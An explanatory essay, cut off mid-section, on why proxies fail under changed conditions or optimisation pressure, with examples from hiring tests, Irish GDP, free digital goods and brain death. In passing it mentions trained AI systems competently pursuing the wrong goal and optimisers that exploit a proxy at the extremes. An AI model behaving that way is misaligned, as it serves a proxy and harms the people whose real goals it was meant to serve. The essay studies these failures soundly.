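# Why proxies break: changed conditions versus optimisation pressure

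## What is a proxy, and what does it mean for one to break?

A proxy is a measure, rule or learned objective that people use in place of a goal that is hard to measure or state in full. For example, lenders look at income because they want to know who will repay, and universities count citations because they want good science. People adopt a proxy because they have seen it correlate with the goal, and it works as long as that correlation holds.

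Proxies stop working for two reasons. Conditions may change so that the old correlation no longer holds, even though nobody has optimised the proxy. Or someone may select on the proxy, or act to raise it, so strongly that the correlation breaks down even though conditions haven't changed.

### Goal, proxy and reference conditions

G usually stands for the goal and M for the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a "regulator" who steers a system. Each possible state of the system has a true value to the regulator, G, but the regulator knows too little to act on G and so acts on a measurable quantity, M. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, list some reasons why G may be out of reach: it may take too long to compute, it may be hard to describe, or nobody may know what it is. Their example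 is being a good scientist, which hardly anyone can quantify. Institutions therefore try to judge scientists by the impact of their work, but impact is also hard to measure, so they end up using citation counts, a proxy for a proxy.

Suppose an employer wants to hire people who will do a job well. Skill at the job is the goal. The employer cannot observe it before hiring, so applicants sit a written test, and the score is the proxy. Over several years the employer has hired people with a wide range of scores, and the higher scorers have mostly done better. The *reference conditions* are the circumstances in which someone has observed the proxy track the goal. Here, they are those years, with their applicants and their kind of work.

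The employer has learned a correlation from them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target in some reference distribution does not establish that the policy with the highest expected proxy value also has the highest expected target value. The choice of a policy depends on the outcomes it would bring about, which may be quite different from the observed outcomes that the correlation describes.

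### Two operations on one picture

We can plot each applicant as a dot, with test score (M) on the horizontal axis and skill (G) on the vertical axis. Under the reference conditions, E, the dots form a cloud that slopes upward. The cloud shows the joint distribution of M and G, written P(M, G | E), which is how often each combination of score and skill occurs.

Changed conditions replace the cloud of dots with a different one. Suppose the firm begins to recruit abroad, and many applicants now take the test in a second language. A low score may reflect weak skill or a weak command of the language, so the dots scatter differently and the distribution becomes P(M, G | E′), even though the employer is no choosier than before. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a change in which cases occur, or in how their features go together, relative to the reference conditions. A case is *out of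 distribution* if it is unlike those in the reference conditions, or unlike the data from which a system learned.

The literature has many everyday examples of changed conditions. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes a program that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a vision model is trained on daytime images and then used at night. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) describes a lender that rates borrowers by income, using a model that may slowly fail as the economy grows and wages rise. The paper calls this *covariate shift*, which means that the mix of inputs changes while the relationship between input and outcome stays the same. That label may be too narrow, because if a given wage no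 longer buys what it used to, the same income no longer indicates the same thing about the borrower, and the relationship has changed too (a *concept shift*).

Optimisation pressure selects part of the cloud without moving any dots. The employer, who used to take every second applicant, now takes only the top one in a hundred, and so deals only with the dots to the right of a line. The relevant distribution is then P(M, G | E, M ≥ c), where c is the cut-off score. Manheim and Garrabrant model selection pressure with this kind of threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the same cut by the share α of cases that pass it, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) accordingly treats strong pressure as the limit in which α goes to zero.

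People can also raise a proxy by acting on the world. If the employer coaches applicants in test technique, their dots move right but not up. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures that follow from pressure into four mechanisms, two of which need only a cut-off. When someone does act, the cloud changes, which raises the question of whether pressure is itself a kind of shift. The picture is still good enough for definitions, because replacing the cloud and selecting from it can each happen without the other.

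### Goodhart's law and the separate study of shift

The best-known statement about broken proxies comes from monetary policy. The Bank of England asked Charles Goodhart, one of its economists, to find out how predictable the British public's demand for money was. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relation of money to incomes and interest rates looked quite stable, both for narrow money and for a broad measure that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank came to prefer the broad measure as its gauge of monetary conditions. It also used his result as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending in 1971, since it could use interest rates for control instead if the demand for money responded to them predictably.

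In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money rose far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart's equation had failed within a couple of years of being estimated. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, the 1984 reprint of a paper he first gave in 1975, Goodhart calls the experience with the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy". The 1975 paper contained the sentence that became Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant quote him as writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

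In 1997 Goodhart reworded the law to describe a government that seeks to rely on a regularity, and dropped the softening "tend to". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with spreading it. All these wordings require that somebody relies on the regularity, so the law doesn't cover a correlation that breaks down while nobody is using it for control. Goodhart's recent work is also about pressure. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, model people who manipulate, at a cost, the inputs to a prediction model after it has learned from clean data.

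The episode behind Goodhart's law may have involved both changed conditions and optimisation pressure. Goodhart recalls that between 1972 and 1974 the existing money-demand equations broke down in most developed countries, and that the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the country's central bank had chosen as its indicator. The general breakdown suggests that conditions had changed for everyone, while the worse failure of the equation for the chosen measure suggests optimisation pressure. This is weak evidence, because the pattern comes from three disturbed years and Goodhart reported it in what he calls a jocular footnote.

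Statisticians and machine learning researchers approached changed conditions from a different starting point. Their standard methods assume that the examples a model learns from and the cases it is later applied to come from the same distribution. *Cross-Lingual Adaptation using Structural Correspondence Learning* (2010) defines *dataset shift* as the general problem that arises when the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs between training and testing, and traces the idea to earlier statistical work on covariate shift and biased samples. This definition does not involve an optimiser. The terminology has been inconsistent for most of its history. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) dates the first attempt to standardise it to a 2012 paper by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who classed "concept drift" as one of several types of dataset shift. *Learning under Concept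 Drift* (2020) nonetheless uses "concept drift" for any change over time in the joint distribution, because a growing number of publications do. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) treats "distribution shift" and "dataset shift" as synonyms.

### Three things that "breaking" can mean

People who say that a proxy has broken may mean that its correlation with the goal has weakened, that it overstates the goal, or that raising it lowers the goal. These meanings are easy to confuse, and some arithmetic on the hiring test shows how much they can differ.

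Let the score be skill plus luck. Skill and luck are independent, both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution around an average of zero, and skill has a variance of 3 against 1 for luck. The employer then becomes choosier and choosier:

| Applicants kept | Correlation of score and skill among them | Average score | Average skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| Top half | 0.72 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
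| Top tenth | 0.58 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Top hundredth | 0.47 | 5.3 | 4.0 |

The correlation falls at every step, because applicants who all have high scores differ little in score, and luck accounts for more of the remaining difference. The score also overstates skill by a growing margin, 0.4 points for the top half and 1.3 for the top 1%, because a very high score is usually partly due to luck. The test is breaking in both senses, yet the employer hires people who are more skilled each time it raises the required score.

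Majka and El-Mhamdi prove more generally that, when the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation among the selected cases goes to zero as the cut-off rises, while the expected goal keeps growing in proportion to the cut-off. (With the figures above, raising an already high cut-off by one point raises expected skill by about three quarters of a point.) They call this outcome *benign*. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier used the correlation to distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a *strong* one, where it is harmful. The benign case would have counted as weak on that scheme even though the goal is still rising, which is a fair reason to look at the goal directly as well as the correlation.

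Suppose instead that beyond a certain score, the extra marks come mostly from applicants who drilled old test papers instead of learning the trade. Raising the cut-off past that point selects for drilling, and the average skill of the people hired falls. This is the kind of breaking that should stop the employer from raising the cut-off further. In a halfway case, the extra marks reflect only luck, and average skill levels off. Raising the cut-off further is then a waste, but the people hired are no worse.

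Further optimisation is harmful only if the expected goal is lower at a higher cut-off than at the present one, because those are the two values that someone deciding whether to optimise further has to compare. The correlation among the survivors, which measures how well the proxy would rank them against one another, is not part of that comparison, and neither is the gap between score and skill. For a proxy that suffers from noise alone, Garrabrant's earlier essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* advises still choosing the option with the highest proxy value, because that option is better in expectation than those below it, even though its proxy value is an overestimate.

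Overstatement does harm when someone relies on the proxy to judge how good the winner is. An employer who promises clients the skill that the scores seem to show will disappoint them. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests using a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first, so that one proxy picks the winner and the other gives an unbiased estimate of how good the winner is. A proxy can overstate a goal only if the two share a scale or someone has turned the proxy into an estimate of the goal. A citation count alone can't overstate scientific merit, because the two are not measured on the same scale.

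Changed conditions can also produce all three kinds of breaking. The test in a second language may just rank people less accurately. After some other change, an old pass mark may indicate less skill than it used to. In a bad case, the relation between score and skill reverses, and ordinary use of the proxy does harm because even a mild preference for high scores picks the worse applicants.

### Why the cause matters

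An employer who sees that recent hires are disappointing knows that something is wrong, but not how to fix it. If the applicants have changed, relaxing the cut-off addresses the wrong problem. The remedy is to notice that the new applicants differ from the old and to check again how score relates to skill among them. Research on out-of-distribution detection aims to catch such differences, with methods that flag cases unlike the training data, such as a night-time image given to a model trained on daytime images. Some knowledge of what has changed is also necessary. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* notes that outcomes in the new conditions cannot be meaningfully predicted without some assumption about the nature of the shift.

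If the employer has been too choosy, a survey of the applicant pool won't reveal the problem, because the pool hasn't changed. The remedy depends on how the pressure broke the proxy. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it leads into a drastically different domain. Where other people may game the measure, it suggests keeping the measure secret. Neither remedy would help the camera at night. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that a proxy needs validation under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide, which past data from the reference conditions cannot provide by themselves.

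The remaining questions include how each cause works alone and what happens to a goal when the concepts that define it no longer fit the new conditions. Trained AI systems that competently pursue the wrong goal are hard to classify under this division, and some of the theory gives reason to doubt that there are two causes at all. Anyone with a broken proxy also needs a way to tell which cause broke it.

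## How does a proxy fail when conditions change and nobody is pushing on it?

A proxy tracks its goal because something makes the two vary together. Test scores, for example, track job skill because skilled people answer more questions correctly, but only while the questions concern the job and little else affects the scores. If the cause of the correlation weakens, or a new cause starts to affect the proxy, the correlation weakens too, even if nobody is using the proxy.

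*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical imaging program that seemed to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) but was really detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat it. Drains and collapsed lungs appeared together in the images because many of the patients had already been treated. Patients who arrive with an undiagnosed collapsed lung have no drain, and they are the ones a detector would help most.

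### Different cases, a changed relation and new combinations

The joint distribution of score and skill is the product of two parts:

P(M, G | E) = P(M | E) × P(G | M, E)

A covariate shift changes only how often each score occurs, while a concept shift changes how skilled the people with a given score are.

A covariate shift does harm when the new cases fall in a range where the proxy was always poor, even though each score still indicates what it did before. Suppose the hiring test is easy, so that beginners' scores vary with their skill but almost every experienced worker gets full marks. If experienced workers replace beginners among the applicants, the score becomes almost useless to the employer, although skill affects scores in the same way as before.

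Now suppose the trade adopts new machines while the test still covers the old ones. The scores may have the same spread as before, but someone who scores 70 is less able to do the job than someone with that score used to be. The employer could study the scores for years without noticing this concept shift. To detect it, she would have to look at how well the people she hired are doing the job.

Both definitions assume that past cases show what a given reading of the proxy goes with. That assumption fails when features that had always occurred together stop doing so. Before modern medicine, a person's breathing and heartbeat did not continue for long after their brain had permanently stopped working. Records from that time can't be used to decide how to classify a patient with a beating heart and no brain function, because there were practically no such patients. The combination had a probability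 of about zero under E, so the probability of G given that combination is undefined in the old data. Franklin and colleagues call this kind of change *model splintering* and relate it to distribution shift. Unlike the other two shifts, it can also make it unclear what G itself should be.

### A proxy that breaks without looking any different

A small calculation shows how far a proxy can deteriorate when nobody selects on it any harder. Let X be an applicant's skill and Z the applicant's command of the language of the test. The goal is skill, so G = X, and the score is the sum, M = X + Z. The two are independent and normally distributed around an average of zero. Then

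correlation of M and G = √(Var X / (Var X + Var Z))

expected G for a score of m = m × Var X / (Var X + Var Z)

At first, the applicants differ a lot in skill and little in language, with variances of 9 for skill and 1 for language. The correlation between score and skill is 0.95, and applicants who score one point higher are on average 0.9 points more skilled. Later, the applicants come from many countries but from schools that train everyone to a similar standard, so the variance is 1 for skill and 9 for language. The correlation falls to 0.32, and an extra point of score now corresponds to only 0.1 points of skill on average. For applicants who score 4 points above average, the expected advantage in skill drops from 3.6 points to 0.4.

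If the employer hires the top half both times, she is no choosier than before, and her recruits' average score is 2.5 both times. Their average skill, however, falls from 2.3 to 0.25. Part of that fall is due to there being fewer outstanding applicants, rather than to the test. An employer who could see skill directly and took the top half would have averaged 2.4 before and 0.8 after. Hiring by the test therefore used to achieve 95% of the possible gain and now achieves 32%, the same figures as the two correlations.

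The scores look exactly the same in both periods, with a variance of 10, so a monitor that compared new scores with old ones would find nothing wrong. If the variance of language had instead risen to 81 while the variance of skill stayed at 9, an extra point of score would also have corresponded to only 0.1 extra points of skill. But the variance of the scores would have risen from 10 to 90, so the employer would have had a warning.

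Whether this is a covariate shift or a concept shift depends on what the employer records. If the employer records only the total score, the mix of scores is the same but the skill behind each score has changed, so this is a concept shift. If the employer records skill and language separately, the mix of applicants has changed but the score is still the sum of the two, so this is a covariate shift. An employer who adds a separate language test can subtract Z from the score and recover skill exactly. Measuring the background causes better can therefore turn a broken relation into a stable one.

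### Ireland's growth in 2015

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value that production within a country adds over a period. Governments and journalists often treat its growth as a proxy for how fast residents are becoming better off. In March 2016, Ireland's Central Statistics Office estimated that GDP had grown by 7.8% in 2015, in a briefing on its *Quarterly National Accounts Balance of Payments Annual & Quarter 4 2015* (2016). Four months later, it raised its estimate to 26.3% in *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016) and described this growth as unprecedented in the economies of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

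Other measures for the same year were far from that figure. The Central Statistics Office compared the GDP figure with consumption and employment, and the OECD (2016) added household income. The table's two measures of national income come from later data in the office's *Modified Gross National Income at Current and Constant Market Prices*.

| Measure | Change from 2014 to 2015 |
|---|---|
| GDP, after inflation | +26.3% |
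| Gross national income, after inflation | +13.7% |
| Household disposable income, after inflation | +4.6% |
| Personal consumption | +4.5% |
| Employment | +2.6% |
| Modified gross national income, after inflation | −0.4% |

The difference came from intellectual property. The OECD says low corporate taxes had drawn large multinationals to move patents and similar assets to Ireland. The Bloomberg View columnist Leonid Bershidsky links the timing to the "Double Irish", an arrangement in which an Irish subsidiary collected a firm's profits and sent most of them as royalties to a company in a tax haven that held the patents. Many firms had used this arrangement, and when Ireland began to outlaw it in 2015, they responded by moving the patents to Ireland.

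When a patent moves to Ireland, GDP rises because the Irish company using it stops paying royalties abroad. The move itself does not raise GDP, according to the Central Statistics Office's *NIE 2016 Frequently Asked Questions*. Suppose an Irish company sells a medicine abroad for €100. It pays a foreign factory €20 to make the medicine and a foreign sister company €70 to use the patent, so the sale adds €10 to Irish GDP. If the Irish company owns the patent, it no longer pays the €70, and the same sale adds €80, with the same factory, workers and customer. In 2015 relocated assets added €300 billion to Ireland's capital stock, and the trade balance in the national accounts rose from €35 billion to €80 billion. Khder et al. note that neither employment nor physical capital grew to match.

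Irish economists already distrusted GDP and preferred gross national income (GNI), which subtracts the profits that belong to foreign owners. GNI also failed in 2015. Patents lose value as they age, and the accounts deduct this depreciation from foreign owners' profits but not from GNI, which is a gross measure. About €25 billion of depreciation on relocated intellectual property therefore counted, in effect, as Irish national income, up from less than €1 billion the year before. GNI was not an independent check on GDP because the same patents distorted both.

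The Economic Statistics Review Group (2016), an expert group convened by the Central Statistics Office to find a better measure, recommended modified gross national income, or GNI*. GNI* is GNI minus depreciation on relocated intellectual property and leased aircraft, and minus the profits of companies that have moved their headquarters to Ireland without moving much of their business. In the first published figures, GDP for 2015 was €262 billion and GNI* was €173 billion. The choice of measure matters for judging public debt. Ireland's debt fell by less than 1% in 2015, but it dropped from 104.5% to 76.9% of GDP. It was still 116.5% of GNI*.

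GNI* is also an imperfect measure of living standards. In the 2019 data, it shrank slightly in 2015 after inflation, even though employment, consumption and household income all grew that year. In current prices it rose by about 9%, so the price adjustment accounts for most of the difference. The office designed GNI* to measure the size of the economy, and household income is a better measure of how households fared.

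Irish GDP still gives odd readings, and some are too low. In 2023, GDP fell by about 3.3% after inflation while GNI* rose by about 6.1%, according to the Central Statistics Office's *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results*. The Central Statistics Office (2026) estimates that GDP fell by 7.0% in the first quarter of 2026 while modified domestic demand, a measure of spending in Ireland that leaves out the largest multinational effects, rose by 0.3%. Marking Irish growth down to correct for the 2015 distortion would have made the 2023 error worse.

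The OECD defends the 2015 figure as a correct measurement of value added, and points out that GDP was never an indicator of material well-being. It also argues that statisticians could not undo the relocations consistently across countries without questionable assumptions. Khder et al. want the international standards to define the ownership of intellectual property more clearly. They disagree about where to record production, but neither position makes GDP growth a good proxy for how residents are doing. It had been a tolerable proxy because, as the OECD observes, firms used to keep most intangible capital where they had produced it. Once that stopped being true, a given rate of GDP growth went with much less growth in residents' incomes, which is a concept shift in the sense above.

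### Free digital goods

Free digital goods can cause the opposite error, in which GDP misses a gain. GDP values what people buy at the price they pay, but the benefit to the buyer is usually larger than the price. Economists call the difference *consumer surplus*. As long as the surplus stays roughly proportional to spending, growth in spending can serve as a proxy for growth in benefit. A heavily used free service changes that proportion.

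Suppose a household used to spend €50 a year on road maps that it would have bought even at €80, which gave it a surplus of €30. A free navigation app replaces the maps, and the household would have to be paid €200 a year to give it up. Its surplus from navigation has risen by €170, while its spending has fallen by €50. If the household spends the €50 on something else, GDP doesn't change. The advertising that pays for the app is mostly a cost to other businesses, so it adds to GDP only indirectly, and its value has no fixed relation to the €200.

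Economists can estimate the missing benefit by asking people how much money they would accept to go without a service for a month. The answers are more credible if researchers then hold some participants to the deal. But these estimates are much less firm than a count of sales. People tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The sums for single services also do not add up to the value of all of them together, because a person who loses only one messaging app can switch to another. The value of a social network to one user also depends on whether the others stay.

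Free goods are a recent example of a long-standing gap in GDP. The OECD notes that GDP leaves out most unpaid household services, so it counts a restaurant's cooking but not a parent's. The Economic Statistics Review Group acknowledges that measures of economic activity are not a sufficient guide to economic welfare, partly because of non-monetary factors. A constant gap would do little harm to GDP growth as a proxy, but the proxy gets worse when the unmeasured part grows at a different rate from the rest. This can happen simply because a new technology makes it profitable to give things away.

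### Heartbeat, ventilators and the definition of death

Doctors and courts long took heartbeat and breathing as the signs that a person was alive. In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee under the anaesthetist Henry Beecher explained why this had worked, in *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (Beecher, Adams, Barger and colleagues, 1968). The brain died within minutes of the heart and breathing stopping, so the absence of a heartbeat was a "sufficiently accurate" criterion of death. With mechanical ventilators, however, doctors could keep the heart beating in a patient whose brain would never work again. They could also bypass the heart for a time while they operated on it. Whether the heart was beating therefore no longer reliably showed whether the brain, or the patient, was alive.

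The committee proposed a new criterion for death, irreversible coma with no discernible activity in the central nervous system. The patient had to be unresponsive even to intense pain, make no movement for at least an hour, and show no reflexes. Doctors were to switch off the ventilator for three minutes to see whether the patient tried to breathe. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the diagnosis, and doctors were to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later. They also had to rule out low body temperature and sedative drugs, either of which can produce the same signs.

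The law still judged death by the old signs. Beecher and colleagues describe a 1958 Arkansas Supreme Court case about a couple in a car accident. The husband died at the scene, and the wife died after 17 days in a coma. A petitioner argued that both had really died in the accident, since neither regained consciousness, and offered to prove it with modern medical science. The court refused to hear the evidence and treated it as settled that someone who is breathing is not dead.

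American legislatures later adopted a broader test. In 1981 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, produced the Uniform Determination of Death Act with the national associations of lawyers and doctors and a presidential commission. Bernat (2023), in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, writes that the Act aimed to make the determination of death more uniform among the states and to write the new neurological standard into law. Under the Act, a person is dead after the irreversible loss either of circulation and breathing or of "all functions of the entire brain" (Buscher, 2022, *The Uniform Determination of Death Act (UDDA)*). Nearly all states adopted some version of it.

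The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, reports that about half of patients diagnosed as brain-dead still have a working hypothalamus, which helps control how concentrated the urine is. These patients pass the accepted medical tests for brain death but do not meet the new legal standard, the loss of all functions of the entire brain. In 2023 the American Academy of Neurology advised that doctors may declare death despite such hormonal activity, which widened the gap between practice and the text of the law.

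The reasoning behind the Act also contained a mistake. According to *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary in the Hastings Center Report, the drafters relied on evidence that the brain keeps the body working as a whole, so that the body dies soon after the brain does. It has since become clear that a body can remain biologically alive for years after a diagnosis of brain death. Loss of brain function was therefore itself a proxy for the breakdown of the organism, and the correlation was much weaker than the drafters believed.

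In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission appointed a committee to revise the Act. One draft would have replaced the loss of all brain functions with permanent coma, permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and loss of brainstem reflexes, bringing the law closer to what doctors test. The National Catholic Bioethics Center and the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (NCBC and USCCB 2023) objected that the draft would replace whole-brain death with partial brain death. The committee stopped work in autumn 2023. Scientific American attributes the decision to a fear that views about death differed too much for many states to adopt any revision. In *By Statute or by Common Law?* (2024), the committee's leaders, Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, call it a pause that leaves time for further deliberation.

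The dispute concerns few deaths: Thumma and colleagues put those determined by neurological criteria at under 0.5% of all deaths in the United States and about 2% of those in hospitals. For nearly everyone else, heartbeat and breathing are still good enough for telling whether someone has died. Checking the old criterion against all deaths would therefore have shown excellent accuracy, even though it failed in almost every hard case.

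Those cases keep reaching courts and hospitals. *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny* (Ma, June 2026) reports on a family suing to stop a hospital from testing their two-year-old daughter for brain death. *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (Stein, 2026) covers a way of retrieving organs that keeps blood flowing through them. The dead donor rule requires that donors be dead before surgeons take vital organs. If doctors declared a donor dead because circulation had stopped, restoring it with a machine makes the loss of circulation harder to call irreversible.

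### Did the proxy fail, or was the goal never precise?

The ethicist Robert Truog, in an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2018), distinguishes between identifying patients who will never wake up and claiming that they are dead. The committee was confident that it could identify such patients, but Truog does not find it entirely intuitive that they are dead. His distinction casts doubt on describing the history of brain death as a better proxy replacing a worse one, because that description assumes that everyone knew what death was and only lacked a good test for it.

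One way to tell the two possibilities apart is to ask whether people would still disagree if they all accepted the same facts about the case. When a surgeon stops a patient's heart during an operation and the patient goes home a week later, nobody thinks the patient was dead in between. People agree about the goal, and the old sign, a stopped heart, was wrong. But when a patient is on a ventilator with no prospect of consciousness, two people can agree about the state of every organ and still disagree about whether the patient is alive. A better scanner would not settle their disagreement, because one thinks a person's life requires the capacity for consciousness and the other thinks a functioning body is enough.

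The proxy failed in the first kind of case, while in the second the goal had never been precise enough. The imprecision did no harm while consciousness, breathing and circulation ended within minutes of one another, because every reasonable definition of death gave the same answer. With the ventilator, those definitions could give different answers, and people had to choose between them.

The Irish figures, like the stopped heart, are mostly a measurement problem. Once economists had looked at household income and employment, they had little reason to think the Irish had become a quarter richer in a year. Some vagueness remains, because "better off" could refer to income, consumption or broader well-being, but none of these grew by anything like 26%. Measurement is also a large part of the problem with valuing free digital goods, but people who agreed on how much money a household would accept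 to give up a social network might still disagree about whether the network made the household better off.

### The objection that this is optimisation too

Someone may object that all of these examples involved plenty of optimisation. Multinationals employ experts to minimise their taxes, Ireland set its tax rates to attract these companies, and doctors developed the ventilator to keep people alive. If people are working hard towards some goal whenever a proxy breaks, it may seem arbitrary to say that conditions changed by themselves.

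The firms that moved their patents to Ireland wanted to pay less tax and would have moved them even if Ireland had never published a GDP figure, so they were not putting pressure on GDP as a proxy. By contrast, a government that manipulates its growth figures, or a transplant centre that turns away risky patients to protect its survival rate, would lose that reason to do so if people stopped looking at the number. This difference also affects how well a repair holds up. Firms that don't care about Irish GDP have no motive to find a way around GNI*, although their next tax arrangement may distort it by accident, whereas people who are paid to raise a number will look for a way around whatever replaces it.

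Whether a failure comes from pressure depends on the proxy, so the same event can be pressure on one proxy and a change in conditions for another. Tax authorities use the place where a company records its profits as a proxy for where it should pay tax, and firms deliberately push on that proxy by relocating their patents. For a statistician who uses GDP to track living standards, the same relocation is a change in conditions, because the firms did it to affect their taxes rather than GDP.

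The reply is weaker for Ireland's government, since politicians who court foreign investment usually welcome the growth that comes with it. Low corporate taxes may have been partly an attempt to raise GDP. But the 2015 jump itself seems unlikely to have been the aim. The statistics office's first estimate was less than a third of the final figure, and a higher national income also increases what a country pays into the EU budget.

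Ventilators are harder to classify. A doctor who attaches one acts directly on breathing, which others use as a sign of life. Any intervention that maintains a sign will weaken its connection with what it used to indicate, whatever the motive. But the doctor attaches the ventilator because the patient needs oxygen to recover, and she would do the same if the law had always defined death by the loss of brain function. If optimisation pressure means effort to raise the proxy, this counts as changed conditions, though causally it looks much like pressure.

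The Harvard committee expected people to have an interest in its proposed criterion. One of its two stated reasons for a new definition of death was that the old one could lead to controversy over obtaining organs for transplantation. A surgeon who needs a heart has a motive to find that a donor meets the test. The committee therefore recommended that the doctors who declare a patient dead take no part in any later transplant from that patient.

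## How does a proxy fail when it is pushed hard in unchanged conditions?

Even if the employer's applicants, trade and test all stay the same, the test can fail as a proxy when she demands ever higher scores or when someone sets out to raise them. *Goodhart Taxonomy* sorts such failures into four mechanisms (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), and Manheim and Garrabrant give each a simple formula. The mechanisms differ in what it takes to produce them, and in whether more pressure worsens results on the goal itself or only the estimate of those results.

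### Regressional: selecting for noise

M = G + normal(μ, σ²)

Here the proxy is the goal plus normally distributed noise (mean μ, variance σ²), like the test score that was skill plus luck. Selecting for a high value of the proxy therefore also selects for noise. *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates this with basketball. Height helps, but the best player was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random 7-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good. Selection alone produces this effect, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure.

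The expected goal is 0.9M when the variances are 9 for the goal and 1 for the noise, as in the earlier example of skill and language. A case with M = 10 has an expected G of 9, and a case with M = 20 has an expected G of 18, so pushing the proxy higher still raises the expected goal. Anyone who needs an accurate estimate of G can multiply M by 0.9.

The noise may also depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow for this while keeping the two jointly normal, and find that the expected goal is still a fixed multiple of a high proxy value:

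multiple = (Var G + Cov) / (Var G + Var noise + 2 Cov)

Cov is the covariance of the goal and the noise. With variances of 9 and 1, a covariance of 2 lowers the multiple from 0.9 to 0.79. A covariance of −2 raises it to 1.17, so the proxy understates the goal. The numerator is the covariance of the goal with the proxy, which is positive whenever the two were positively correlated under the reference conditions. If goal and proxy are jointly normal, selecting on such a proxy therefore never lowers the expected goal, however strict the selection. When selection alone does harm, the cause must be a departure from joint normality.

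### Extremal: a bend beyond the range that anyone has checked

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for high proxy values leads into a range where the proxy's usual relation to the goal does not hold. Suppose height is used as a proxy for basketball ability. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. Picking the tallest person is enough to cause this failure, without any intervention.

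Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In *model insufficiency*, the relation between proxy and goal is the same everywhere, but people have approximated it from a limited range or preferred a simpler measure:

M = G(s) + G′(s)

Here s is the state of the system, and G′ is the simplification's error. This error is small in the observed states but large in some of the states that selection reaches. For example, suppose the true relation is G = M − 0.05M², so the error is 0.05M². The table compares this curve with the straight line from the regressional example.

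| Proxy M | Goal if G = 0.9M | Goal if G = M − 0.05M² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 20 | 18 | 0 |
| 30 | 27 | −15 |

For values of M up to 2, the line and the curve never differ by more than 0.05. If individual cases scatter around the true relation with a standard deviation of 1, even 1,600 observations near M = 1 would barely be enough to detect the difference. Someone who has checked the proxy only in this range will therefore think that raising it always raises the goal. On the curve, the goal rises until M = 10, where it peaks at 5, and then falls with every further increase in the proxy.

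The second version is a *change in regime*, in which the relation differs between regions:

G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a

Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. People may have learned correctly how measured wind speed relates to damage below that point, but the relation is different above it. In this formula, the harm is a single drop in the goal. If a = 10, x = 0 and y = −6, the goal falls from 10 to about 4 as the proxy passes 10, then rises again and is back at 10 when M = 16. So somebody who sees the goal fall after a small increase in pressure can't conclude that it will keep falling.

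### A limit on what is possible

A proxy can also fail at the extreme because only some combinations of proxy and goal values can occur. *Goodhart Taxonomy* takes a proxy and a goal that are jointly normal and positively correlated, and removes every point outside a large circle around the average. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8 and the circle has a radius of 5.

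| Proxy value | Expected goal without the circle | Highest possible goal inside the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0 |

Drawing random points and keeping the one with the highest proxy value works well at first, because larger samples contain points that are better on both measures. Beyond a proxy value of about 3.9, the points expected from the old correlation lie outside the circle. Any further gain in the proxy then requires a lower goal value, and the point with the highest proxy value has a goal value of zero, which is only average. Budgets can have a similar effect. A school with a fixed number of teaching hours may have to stop teaching everything the test leaves out to get the highest possible test results.

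Random sampling would take a very long time to reach the edge. Even without the circle, only about one point in 20,000 has a proxy value above 3.9, and inside the circle fewer than one in a trillion has a value above 4.9. An employer choosing among a few hundred applicants would never notice the limit. An optimiser that can construct its candidates, instead of sampling them at random, might reach the edge much sooner.

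### When errors have heavier tails than the goal

Independent noise did no harm in the regressional example, but it can if very large errors are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a variable X *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Formally, e^(tx) × P(X > x) must grow without limit as x increases, for every positive t. Their example is financial returns.

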